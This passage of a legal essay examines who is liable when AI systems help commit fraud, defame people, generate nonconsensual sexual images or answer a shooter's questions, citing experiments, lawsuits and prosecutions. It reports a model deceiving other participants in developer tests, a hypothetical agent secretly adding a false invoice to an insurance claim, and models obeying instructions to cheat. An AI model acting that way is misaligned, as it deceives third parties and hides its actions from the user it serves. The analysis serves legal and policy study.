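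Developers have published warnings about instructions like this one. In tests Anthropic reported in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when told to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A warning the owner never read does not make him reckless, but it may help to show that he was negligent.

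Even a reckless owner may not be guilty, because many of the relevant offences require more than recklessness. Under England's Fraud Act, the defendant must know that the representation "is, or might be" untrue. An owner who realised that the software might send his insurer a false claim would have a weak defence, while one who had no idea that it would contact the insurer would have a much stronger one. If the software had hacked into a bank account, he could say that he did not know it would gain unauthorised access to anything, and the Computer Misuse Act requires that knowledge. In the United States, wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, although some courts infer this from reckless indifference to whether a statement is true. Carelessness alone is not enough for fraud in either country.

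This owner does not fit clearly into Panattoni's division. He did not set out to harm anyone, so his request was not clearly malicious, but he seems more at fault than someone who uses AI lawfully and is unlucky.

### Does delegation make people more dishonest?

People who would never write "lie to my insurer" may be comfortable asking for the best possible result. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six earned them six cents whatever the die showed. One group reported the results themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it.

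| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Rules | Specified what to report for each number | 75% |
| Examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train the program | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. The researchers think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid telling the machine exactly how to cheat, and so avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

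The stakes were tiny, since everyone saw the same ten rolls, which paid an honest person 35 cents and a complete cheat 60 cents. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a person who left it in the middle counted as a partial cheat. That probably exaggerates the difference between the dial and the other methods. But honesty fell so much that it would be surprising if the dial explained all of it, and the result held when the researchers changed the labels.

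Setting the dial resembles the car owner's request for money, but an innocent explanation is less plausible. There are honest ways to make $50,000, though few would work by Friday, whereas a participant could raise the profit only by having the program misreport the rolls. Someone who turned the dial all the way to profit would find it hard to claim not to have known what would follow.

The results were less dramatic when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they do with a chatbot. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human helper and an AI model. They said about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from AI than from humans. In a later experiment about declaring earnings for tax, participants asked the AI to cheat slightly more, telling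 it to declare about 83% of their income, compared with 85% for a human helper.

The human helpers obeyed only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models obeyed about 60–95%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to current software. The human refusals are likely to remain relevant, because a fraudster who needs human help risks meeting someone who says no or calls the police, and avoids that risk if software will do the job.

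### When the user asks for something lawful

Suppose instead that the owner's car seat really is torn, and he asks an AI agent to claim the cost of repairing it. The software adds a false invoice to the claim without telling him. He does not intend to deceive anyone, and he is not reckless unless he realises that this might happen. Like a relative who files a false claim in good faith, he is not guilty of fraud. The prosecution cannot rely on the innocent-agent doctrine, because it requires a guilty person behind the innocent one. But if he notices the invoice and submits the claim anyway, he commits an ordinary fraud.

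Panattoni distinguishes two kinds of unintended harm that could apply here: emergence, when a system behaves in a way that people could not predict, and overreliance, when a person trusts its output too much. She argues that civil claims and regulation may not be enough for such harms in the long run, because "the result of interactions remains a crime" even when it is hard to find a guilty mind. Most criminal lawyers would reply that without a guilty mind there is no fraud, even if a false invoice caused a loss. If blame still seems fitting, the loss may leave a responsibility gap. Whether the company behind the software should answer for the loss is a separate question.

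The insurer may be able to get its money back without showing that anyone was at fault, since courts generally allow people to recover money they paid by mistake. A stranger defrauded by the software might have to sue the user for negligence. *Should Generative AI Have a Significant Effect on Questions of Liability*, a prize-winning student essay by Oh, lists what a claimant must prove in England: a duty of care, a breach of it, a recognised kind of damage, causation, and a loss that is not too remote. Purely financial loss usually does not qualify, which Oh notes is a problem for victims of deepfake fraud. A careless user might therefore have to pay for damage to a stranger's property but not for the stranger's lost savings.

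Under a 2024 Utah law, a business accused of breaching the state's consumer protection statutes cannot argue in its defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act.

Carelessness can lead to a criminal conviction when someone is hurt. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme, and she pleaded guilty. Her job was to watch the road, whereas a person who asks an AI agent to fill in a form has not usually agreed to watch everything it does. A court might expect more of an accountant who uses an agent for clients.

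### What prompts and logs can prove

Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A log might show that the user named the victim, turned down an honest method, reworded a request after the software refused it, or asked how to avoid getting caught. If the car owner typed that he wanted to cheat his insurer and then submitted the claim, the prompt would be very strong evidence of intent. Without the claim, the prompt would be weaker evidence, since a novelist or fraud investigator might type the same words.

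Logs are less useful when a prompt is vaguely worded. In the die-roll experiment, the people who wrote the instructions classed about 25% of them as dishonest, but outside readers classed 40% that way. Almost all the disagreement was over requests to cheat a little. The writers had a reason to flatter themselves, and the readers could not know what the writers had been thinking, so we cannot tell from the experiment who was right. A jury reading a defendant's prompts would face the same difficulty.

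A model may also give different answers to the same prompt, as Just Security points out, so running the prompt again in court would not show what the defendant saw. Prosecutors would need the original output. Even a complete log may not prove who typed the prompts, or that the user read the relevant part of an AI agent's long report on what it had done.

A careful fraudster may learn to type only "by any means". Prosecutors would then have to rely largely on what he did afterwards, such as whether he asked why his insurer had sent him $50,000 and whether he gave the software the same task again the next month.

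## Who is responsible when the generated content is itself unlawful?

A scam script or a chatbot's advice on how to hurt someone does no harm until somebody uses it. Other content is unlawful as soon as somebody publishes it, or even makes it. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a builder is a swindler, it has already damaged the builder's reputation. A man who uses software to turn a colleague's holiday photograph into a nude commits an offence in England even if he never shows the picture to anyone.

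False accusations generated by a model are usually unintended, while fake nude images made from someone's photograph are usually made because somebody asked for them.

### A lie that nobody told

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and telling one other person counts as publication. In the United States, the victim must also show that the publisher was at fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private people usually need to prove only negligence. The Supreme Court introduced these rules to protect free speech, because a newspaper that had to pay damages for every honest mistake would leave out true stories it could not prove.

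English law is much stricter. In *E Hulton & Co v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic sketch about Artemus Jones, a churchwarden enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The paper said it had invented the character. A barrister called Artemus Jones sued, friends testified that they had taken the sketch to be about him, and the House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750 in damages. Claimants must now also show serious harm to their reputation, but the publisher's good faith is still not generally a defence.

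A writer at the newspaper invented the churchwarden. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly selecting a likely next piece of text, so it can produce a detailed accusation that appears in no source and that no employee has read. An American claimant must therefore find fault elsewhere, such as in how the company built and tested the model or in what it did after someone complained.

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the foundation's founder was suing Walters for embezzlement. Walters called the embezzlement case nonexistent in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, had doubts at once and knew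 within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

The court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. Law professor Eric Goldman's commentary on the case, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes three grounds for the ruling. The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that it might.

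The second ground was fault. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to make things up, but the judge thought this would amount to strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful it had been. She also found that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice, since its expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.

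Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. His lawyer said they were considering their options, according to the ABA Journal, but no appeal seems to have followed.

The case was too weak to settle much. Few people who ask a chatbot about a stranger have Riehl's inside knowledge. Goldman points out that if warnings are enough to prevent liability, no more cases of this kind can be brought. He also points out that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it.

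### Customers who believed it

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a much better case. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River says it tried to correct the error with Google's own tools but failed. It sued Google on 11 March 2025.

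Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, link to sources. According to the complaint, which Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* describes, none of the linked pages mentioned such a lawsuit. Customers believed the statement, and Wolf River says it lost money as a result. Wolf River may also be a private claimant that needs to prove only negligence. Google moved the case to a federal court in 2025, and no court appears to have decided yet whether Google is liable.

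A public figure has to prove what the company knew, which is easiest if they have already told the company about the false statements. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, complained publicly and by email from December 2023 that Google's chatbots were making false statements about him, and he wrote twice to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 later statements, including false accusations of rape and a shooting that never happened.

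On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage, and Google had agreed to assume for the time being that an AI output can be defamatory. The judge therefore took no view on whether Starbuck's claim would succeed. (He had previously sued Meta over its chatbot, and they settled within four months.)

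Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot. He says it admitted that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered a bias against its executives' political opponents. Google replied that he could hardly rely on the word of a chatbot that he accused of constantly making things up. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the software could inspect its own programming. Google is probably right, because a chatbot asked how many people received its false statements will often produce a plausible number whether or not it has access to any records. The letters to the legal department are much better evidence of what Google knew.

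James Keene, a former FBI operative, makes a similar argument in Chicago. He says AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that the false statements continued until late September, long after he had told Google about them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

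An engineer who knows about a false statement may still not know how to stop it, because a model may generate the same claim in different words for the next person who asks. One solution is to filter the victim's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer instead of printing certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been in prison. This protects the mayor, but it also prevents people from asking about anyone else with his name.

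### German courts order companies to stop

Two German courts did not have to decide whether anyone was at fault because the claimants wanted an order to stop, not damages. German courts can make such an order against whoever causes the harm, regardless of fault.

On 6 August 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user of the social network X with a list of organisations that it said depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any. On 23 September the Hamburg regional court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true.

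The court thought it made no difference that an AI had written the post. It reasoned that readers would take Grok's statements as based on facts because Grok described them that way, and that xAI had adopted the statements by presenting them on an account it ran. The order was provisional, and the published text lists its finality as unknown.

A Munich court examined this question in more detail in LG München I (2026). A Google AI Overview had stated that two book and magazine publishers were known for dubious business practices, apparently because it had confused them with other companies. Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which under German case law has to act only once someone reports an obvious violation.

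The court rejected this on 28 May 2026. The overview began by answering "yes" when asked whether the publishers were swindlers, arranged its accusations under its own headings, and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced the overview, and it could have compared the text with the sources. The judges also worried that victims would otherwise have no remedy, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never said anything about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a less obvious falsehood could stay up indefinitely.

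Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges compared this to a newspaper's front page, where the publisher is liable for a false headline even if the correct story is inside, because some people read only the headline. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if nobody could rely on it. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact. That argument is hard to reconcile with offering the Overviews as answers.

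TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google plans to appeal the Munich judgment. Even if the judgment is upheld, it only requires Google to stop making the statements. It does not settle whether the publishers could recover damages for lost sales, which normally requires fault under German law.

### Whose words are they?

In the United States, a company may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue X over a user's post. But the protection does not cover information that the company itself is responsible for creating "in whole or in part".

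Suppose a chatbot writes that a dentist drinks at work. There are at least three ways in which this could happen:

- A user asked for a nasty review saying that the dentist drinks. The accusation is the user's, and the model supplied only the prose.
- A user asked about the dentist, and the model accurately summarised a web page that made the accusation. The accusation is the source's.
- A user asked for the dentist's opening hours, and the model added the drinking. Neither the user nor any source made the accusation, which leaves the company.

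The test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) roughly fits these cases. A federal appeals court held that a website loses its Section 230 protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling is not a material contribution, but a summary that changed "accused" to "convicted" probably would be. On the facts Wolf River and Starbuck allege, the companies they sued would have little chance of keeping their protection under this test.

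Defenders of a broader reading of Section 230 argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to what a user typed. This argument is too broad because it would also protect human writers, who learn their words and most of their facts from others but cannot escape a libel suit by pointing to what they have read. During oral argument in a 2023 case about recommendation algorithms, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates content goes beyond selecting or digesting what others wrote, and may not be protected. That was only a remark, and no federal appeals court appears to have decided the question. In its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, Google argued about publication, malice and damages, not Section 230.

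Even a good Section 230 defence may now be less valuable to a company. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in a social media case that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, thinks this removes the law's most important benefit, which was ending bad cases before they became expensive.

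### Grok and the bikini requests

In late December 2025, X let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. People could also reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it. Many asked it to put women in bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly, often beneath the woman's own picture. Some of the images showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company had sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images, so the figure for children rests on about a hundred pictures. The group counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised and did not look at the requests, so we cannot tell how many of the images altered a real person's photograph without consent. Even if only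 a small fraction did, there were many victims.

In early January 2026 Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited image generation on the site to paying customers, a move the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. Less than a week later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reporters soon found that Grok's separate app would still make these edits.

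Authorities mostly investigated the companies, although Musk had pointed to the users:

- **California.** The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images.
- **The UK.** On 12 January the regulator Ofcom began investigating whether X had broken its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023 to protect people from illegal content. It can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The data protection regulator opened its own inquiry in February.
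- **The EU.** On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to decide whether X had properly assessed the risks before it released these features.

Ofcom's inquiry exposed a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, and Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service.

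A court in Amsterdam acted before either Ofcom or the Commission had announced a decision. On 26 March 2026 it issued a preliminary injunction ordering xAI and Grok not to generate or distribute images in the Netherlands that undress people without their consent, according to MEXC's *Dutch court rules vs Grok over AI-generated 'undressing' images* (2026). The fine is €100,000 a day. xAI had argued that it could not rule out all abuse and should not have to pay for what malicious users did.

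Other plaintiffs have sued on the same theory, that the company should answer for what its tool produced. Baltimore sued xAI, X and SpaceX under consumer protection law that week, Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Grok to Halt Nonconsensual Nude Images* reports. The British MP Jess Asato is suing xAI for damages over explicit images of her, Çıtak's *UK lawmaker sues xAI over explicit Grok-generated deepfakes* reports.

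### Maker, sharer, host and toolmaker

The main federal statute in the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made images, which it calls digital forgeries. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or that harm resulted. English law also covers people who make such an image or ask for one.

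| Role | US federal law | English law |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The Act does not cover making an image of an adult and keeping it private. Other laws cover many images of children. | Since 6 February 2026, a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one. Making indecent images of children was already a crime. |
| Sharer | Up to two years in prison for an image of an adult, and three for an image of a child. | Sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, is a crime. |
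| Host | Since May 2026, must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this. | Must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, or face a fine from Ofcom. |
| Toolmaker | No offence in the Act aimed at supplying the software. | The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed an offence for tools made to produce images of child abuse. The government later promised one for "nudification" tools. |

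Many of the Grok images fall outside the American offence because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct, but not images of women in bikinis. The English definition includes people whose breasts, buttocks or genitals are covered only by underwear, so lawyers could argue about whether a bikini counts.

It can also be hard to say who shared an image, because the Grok account posted many of them itself. The Hamburg court's reasoning about the Campact post would suggest that xAI published those images. But the American offence requires the publisher to act knowingly, and xAI's employees may not have known about a particular image. The user did know, so prosecutors could argue that the user wilfully caused the publication through Grok. Section 230 would not protect xAI or the user, because it has no effect on federal criminal law.

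A toolmaker might also be guilty of helping its users commit a crime. According to Just Security, American prosecutors would have to show that the company meant to further the crime, and knowing that some customers misuse a product is not usually enough. Intent is easier to infer if a company has designed its service around unlawful uses. The maker of an app that only removes clothes from photographs therefore faces much more legal risk than the maker of a general image editor, even if the editor produces more of these images.

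### United States v. Anderegg

Users can face prosecution even when no real person appears in the image. In May 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion, a widely available image model, to make thousands of sexually explicit pictures of children who did not exist. They said he had sent some of the pictures to a 15-year-old boy, and they cited his prompts as evidence of his intent.

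In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made child pornography, partly because making it abused no child. Prosecutors therefore charged Anderegg under a law against obscene images of children that applies even when the child is not real. The Constitution does not generally protect obscenity, which has a narrow legal meaning in the United States.

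However, the Constitution protects people who keep obscene material at home, under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge for that reason. He let the other charges proceed, including producing obscene material and sending it to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal.

The man may be free to keep a picture that he committed a crime by making. This odd result follows from the two precedents. The Supreme Court allows states to punish private possession of real child pornography because a child suffered to produce it, and prosecutors could not point to such a child here. They might have a better argument based on the training data. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of links to images that developers had used to train versions of Stable Diffusion.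 But tracing a particular generated picture to a particular child would be very difficult.

Nobody charged the developers of Stable Diffusion, who had not asked for the pictures.

### The person who asked

In an interview for Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025), Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, doubted that an engineer could be liable for generated text, because the user's questions influence it so heavily. Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics consultancy, disagreed, saying that developers have to take responsibility for the chatbot because they design it and choose its training data.

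Hall's argument works best for images, since Anderegg's requests described what he wanted, as did most requests to put a named woman in a bikini. The argument works badly for defamation, since Riehl only wanted a summary and Wolf River's customers were looking up a solar company. Riehl did nothing wrong by asking, though if he had printed the accusation, he would have become a publisher himself and might have had to pay damages.

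This explains why criminal law on images can focus mostly on the user, and why defamation claimants sue the company. But the company may also be at fault when the user is guilty. A user who asks for one nude picture is responsible for that picture, while the company decided to offer the feature to millions of people and to leave it running for two weeks after the complaints began. The regulators are investigating decisions like these.

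Sometimes an image resembles the defamation cases more closely. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge, a technology news site, used a new Grok video feature to request Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival, and chose a setting called "spicy". The video showed Swift tearing off her clothes, although the reporter had not asked for nudity. The English offence of creating an intimate image requires an intention to create one. Someone who picks "spicy" may have trouble denying that intention, but a user who asked only for a festival video and got the same result would have a good defence. Swift could then complain only about the company, and a prosecutor would have to find someone there who had intended to create the intimate image.

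## Can a company be guilty of a crime its chatbot advised on?

In a much graver case, prosecutors in Florida are looking for a guilty mind inside a company. On 21 April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shares the guilt for a mass shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. Investigators say the accused gunman, a student called Phoenix Ikner, consulted ChatGPT while planning the attack. If they are right, using a chatbot makes him no less guilty, but it is much less clear that OpenAI shares his guilt.

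The shooting, on 17 April 2025, killed two men. Reports give the number of other people injured as five or six. According to the police chief in the City of Tallahassee's *Statement from Chief Revell* (2025), gunfire injured five people and another was hurt while running away. Neither figure includes Ikner, whom the police shot. WTXL reports that the indictment has seven counts of attempted murder, but that charge does not require the victim to have been hit.

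### What the logs are said to show

Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that, by Uthmeier's account, Ikner asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus would be busy. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. The evidence in Ikner's own case includes more than 200 AI messages.

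OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual information that was widely available to the public, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She also said the company had contacted law enforcement about the account after the shooting. Even if this reply is accurate, it may not be a complete defence, because people can be accomplices by helping as well as by encouraging. Help can count even if it was available elsewhere, as when a getaway driver helps robbers who could have taken a taxi.

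Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for charts of its managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). These records could show who was in charge and what risks they had considered, but are unlikely to show that anyone at OpenAI had heard of Ikner before he opened fire.

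Uthmeier later widened the investigation to cover the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. The investigation was still open in September. As of December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have charged OpenAI or its employees. The court had set Ikner's trial for 19 October, but his lawyer asked for more time at a May hearing, ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time* (2026) reports.

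### "If ChatGPT were a person"

Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), he based this on Florida's law on principals, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the perpetrator if the crime is committed or attempted.

This covers the accomplice's act but not their state of mind. Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires that the defendant "had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". The defendant must also have done or said something that was meant to help or encourage the crime and actually did.

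The US Supreme Court takes a similar view of federal law. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), somebody fired a gun when a small marijuana sale went wrong, and prosecutors charged Rosemond with aiding the use of a gun in a drug crime. The Court held that he was guilty only if he knew about the gun early enough to back out. An accomplice must intend to help with the whole crime charged, so helping with the drug deal was not enough. In a footnote, the Court left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used".

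In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for helping the group by letting it post and by recommending its videos. The case was a civil one under an antiterrorism statute, but the US Supreme Court applied ordinary principles of complicity. It unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Two years later, the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales by dealers, because knowing that some dealers break the law is different from taking part in their crimes.

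OpenAI's position is weaker than Twitter's in one respect, because ChatGPT composed answers to Ikner's questions, whereas Twitter carried messages between other people. The Court said in *Taamneh* that more direct help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge, so a prosecutor could argue that a tailored answer calls for less proof of what OpenAI knew. But the prosecutor would still need some proof of knowledge, especially in a murder case.

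English law is somewhat easier for prosecutors. Under *R v Jogee* (2016), an accomplice must know what the offender is going to do and intend to help, but need not want the crime to happen. Someone who hands a weapon to a man he knows is on his way to commit murder may therefore be guilty even if he does not care whether the murder takes place.

Suppose librarians at the university had answered the same questions. If each question had reached a different librarian, none of them would be guilty, but if one librarian had answered them all shortly before the attack, a jury might well conclude that she had realised what he was planning. She could reply that she had taken him for a novelist or a frightened student, and even if the jury did not believe her, it would have to decide whether she meant to help. Prosecutors might well charge her, since a charge requires much less evidence than a conviction.

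Uthmeier's remark may therefore be right about the charge. But by imagining ChatGPT as a person, it assumes that ChatGPT has a mind, which is the missing element. A court could ask how a person who gave those answers understood them. His September statement, quoted in The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), is closer to the law: "A chatbot cannot be charged", he said, but the corporation that built it can.

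### Borrowing a mind from an employee

A company can commit a crime. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railway's assistant traffic manager had paid a sugar refiner secret rebates on its freight, which a federal statute prohibited. The railway argued that punishing it would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the railway's conviction, and federal courts now generally hold a company guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code makes it harder to convict a company of most serious offences, because it requires that the board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

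Under both rules, the company is guilty because a human being is. To convict OpenAI as an accomplice to murder in the ordinary way, prosecutors would have to prove that:

1. an employee helped or encouraged Ikner,
2. that employee intended the shooting to happen, and
3. the employee was doing their job and acting at least partly for OpenAI's benefit.

The case fails at the first two steps. ChatGPT gave the help, and nothing made public so far suggests that any employee read the messages before the shooting. Employees trained the model and sold it, which in a broad sense helped everyone who used it, but they did not know Ikner existed. Combining the software's help with an employee's awareness that some user may commit a murder would not be enough, because that awareness is not an intention that Ikner should commit one.

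Wilful blindness does not fill the gap either, because it applies only to a particular fact that someone already suspects. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day. An executive could be practically certain that one of them was planning something terrible and still have no reason to suspect any particular user.

An older case shows what a company with a guilty mind looks like. In 1983 Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and ten years later a man in Maryland followed its advice when he murdered three people for money. The victims' relatives sued. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not prevent the case from going ahead. For the purposes of that ruling, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession,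 and a general-purpose chatbot provides much less evidence of that intention than a manual for contract killers does.

### Adding up what employees know

Large companies divide up their work, so there may be no single employee who knows enough to be guilty. American courts have sometimes dealt with this by adding together what several employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but did not. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, and the appeals court approved this instruction. The appeals court also accepted that the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties could show that it had broken the law wilfully.

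Other courts have been wary of this doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a civil fraud case, the appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury combine facts that different employees had innocently known to find that the company had knowingly lied.

Pooling employees' knowledge would not help prosecutors much in Florida. The bank's tellers saw the cheques, but if nobody at OpenAI saw Ikner's messages, there is no employee knowledge to combine. A court could treat text on a company's servers as something the company knows, but then an email provider would know about every crime its customers discuss. Even if a court accepted that, the doctrine combines only knowledge, so it could not establish an intention to kill if no employee had one.

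In another case, OpenAI's staff did know about the user. Months before the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the company had banned an account belonging to the attacker. Michigan Public, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the posts alarmed employees enough that they considered calling the police. Prosecutors relying on what employees knew would have a stronger case here than in Ikner's. They would still lack evidence that anyone at the company wanted a massacre, and the ban suggests the opposite.

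### Charging the company with its own failings

Under Australia's federal criminal code, a company can sometimes be convicted without a guilty individual. A prosecutor can prove the company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required obedience to the law. Prosecutors have rarely used this provision. It might fit a case in which a company pressed its staff to ignore warnings, and Florida has subpoenaed the kind of documents that would prove this. But corporate culture can establish only the company's state of mind. The code still requires an employee, legal agent or officer of the company to perform the physical part of the crime, and ChatGPT is none of these.

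Britain has gone further for certain economic crimes by punishing companies that fail to prevent them. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an employee or anyone else performing services for it commits a fraud intended to benefit the organisation or its clients. Nobody in management needs to have known. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

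This offence would not cover the shooting even if it extended to murder, because Ikner was a customer who performed no services for OpenAI. A legislature could create a wider offence of running a chatbot without reasonable precautions against helping people commit serious violence. This would avoid the problem of the missing mind, because prosecutors would not have to prove complicity. The company would be guilty of careless management, and a conviction would not imply that anyone there wanted people to die.

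A company can already be guilty of homicide, and Florida's manslaughter statute covers killing by "culpable negligence", which means a gross and flagrant disregard for human life. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment. After 110 people died in a ValuJet crash in Florida in 1996, Miami prosecutors charged SabreTech, a maintenance contractor that had mishandled oxygen canisters on the plane, with murder and manslaughter. That case ended in 2001 with a plea to a single hazardous waste count.

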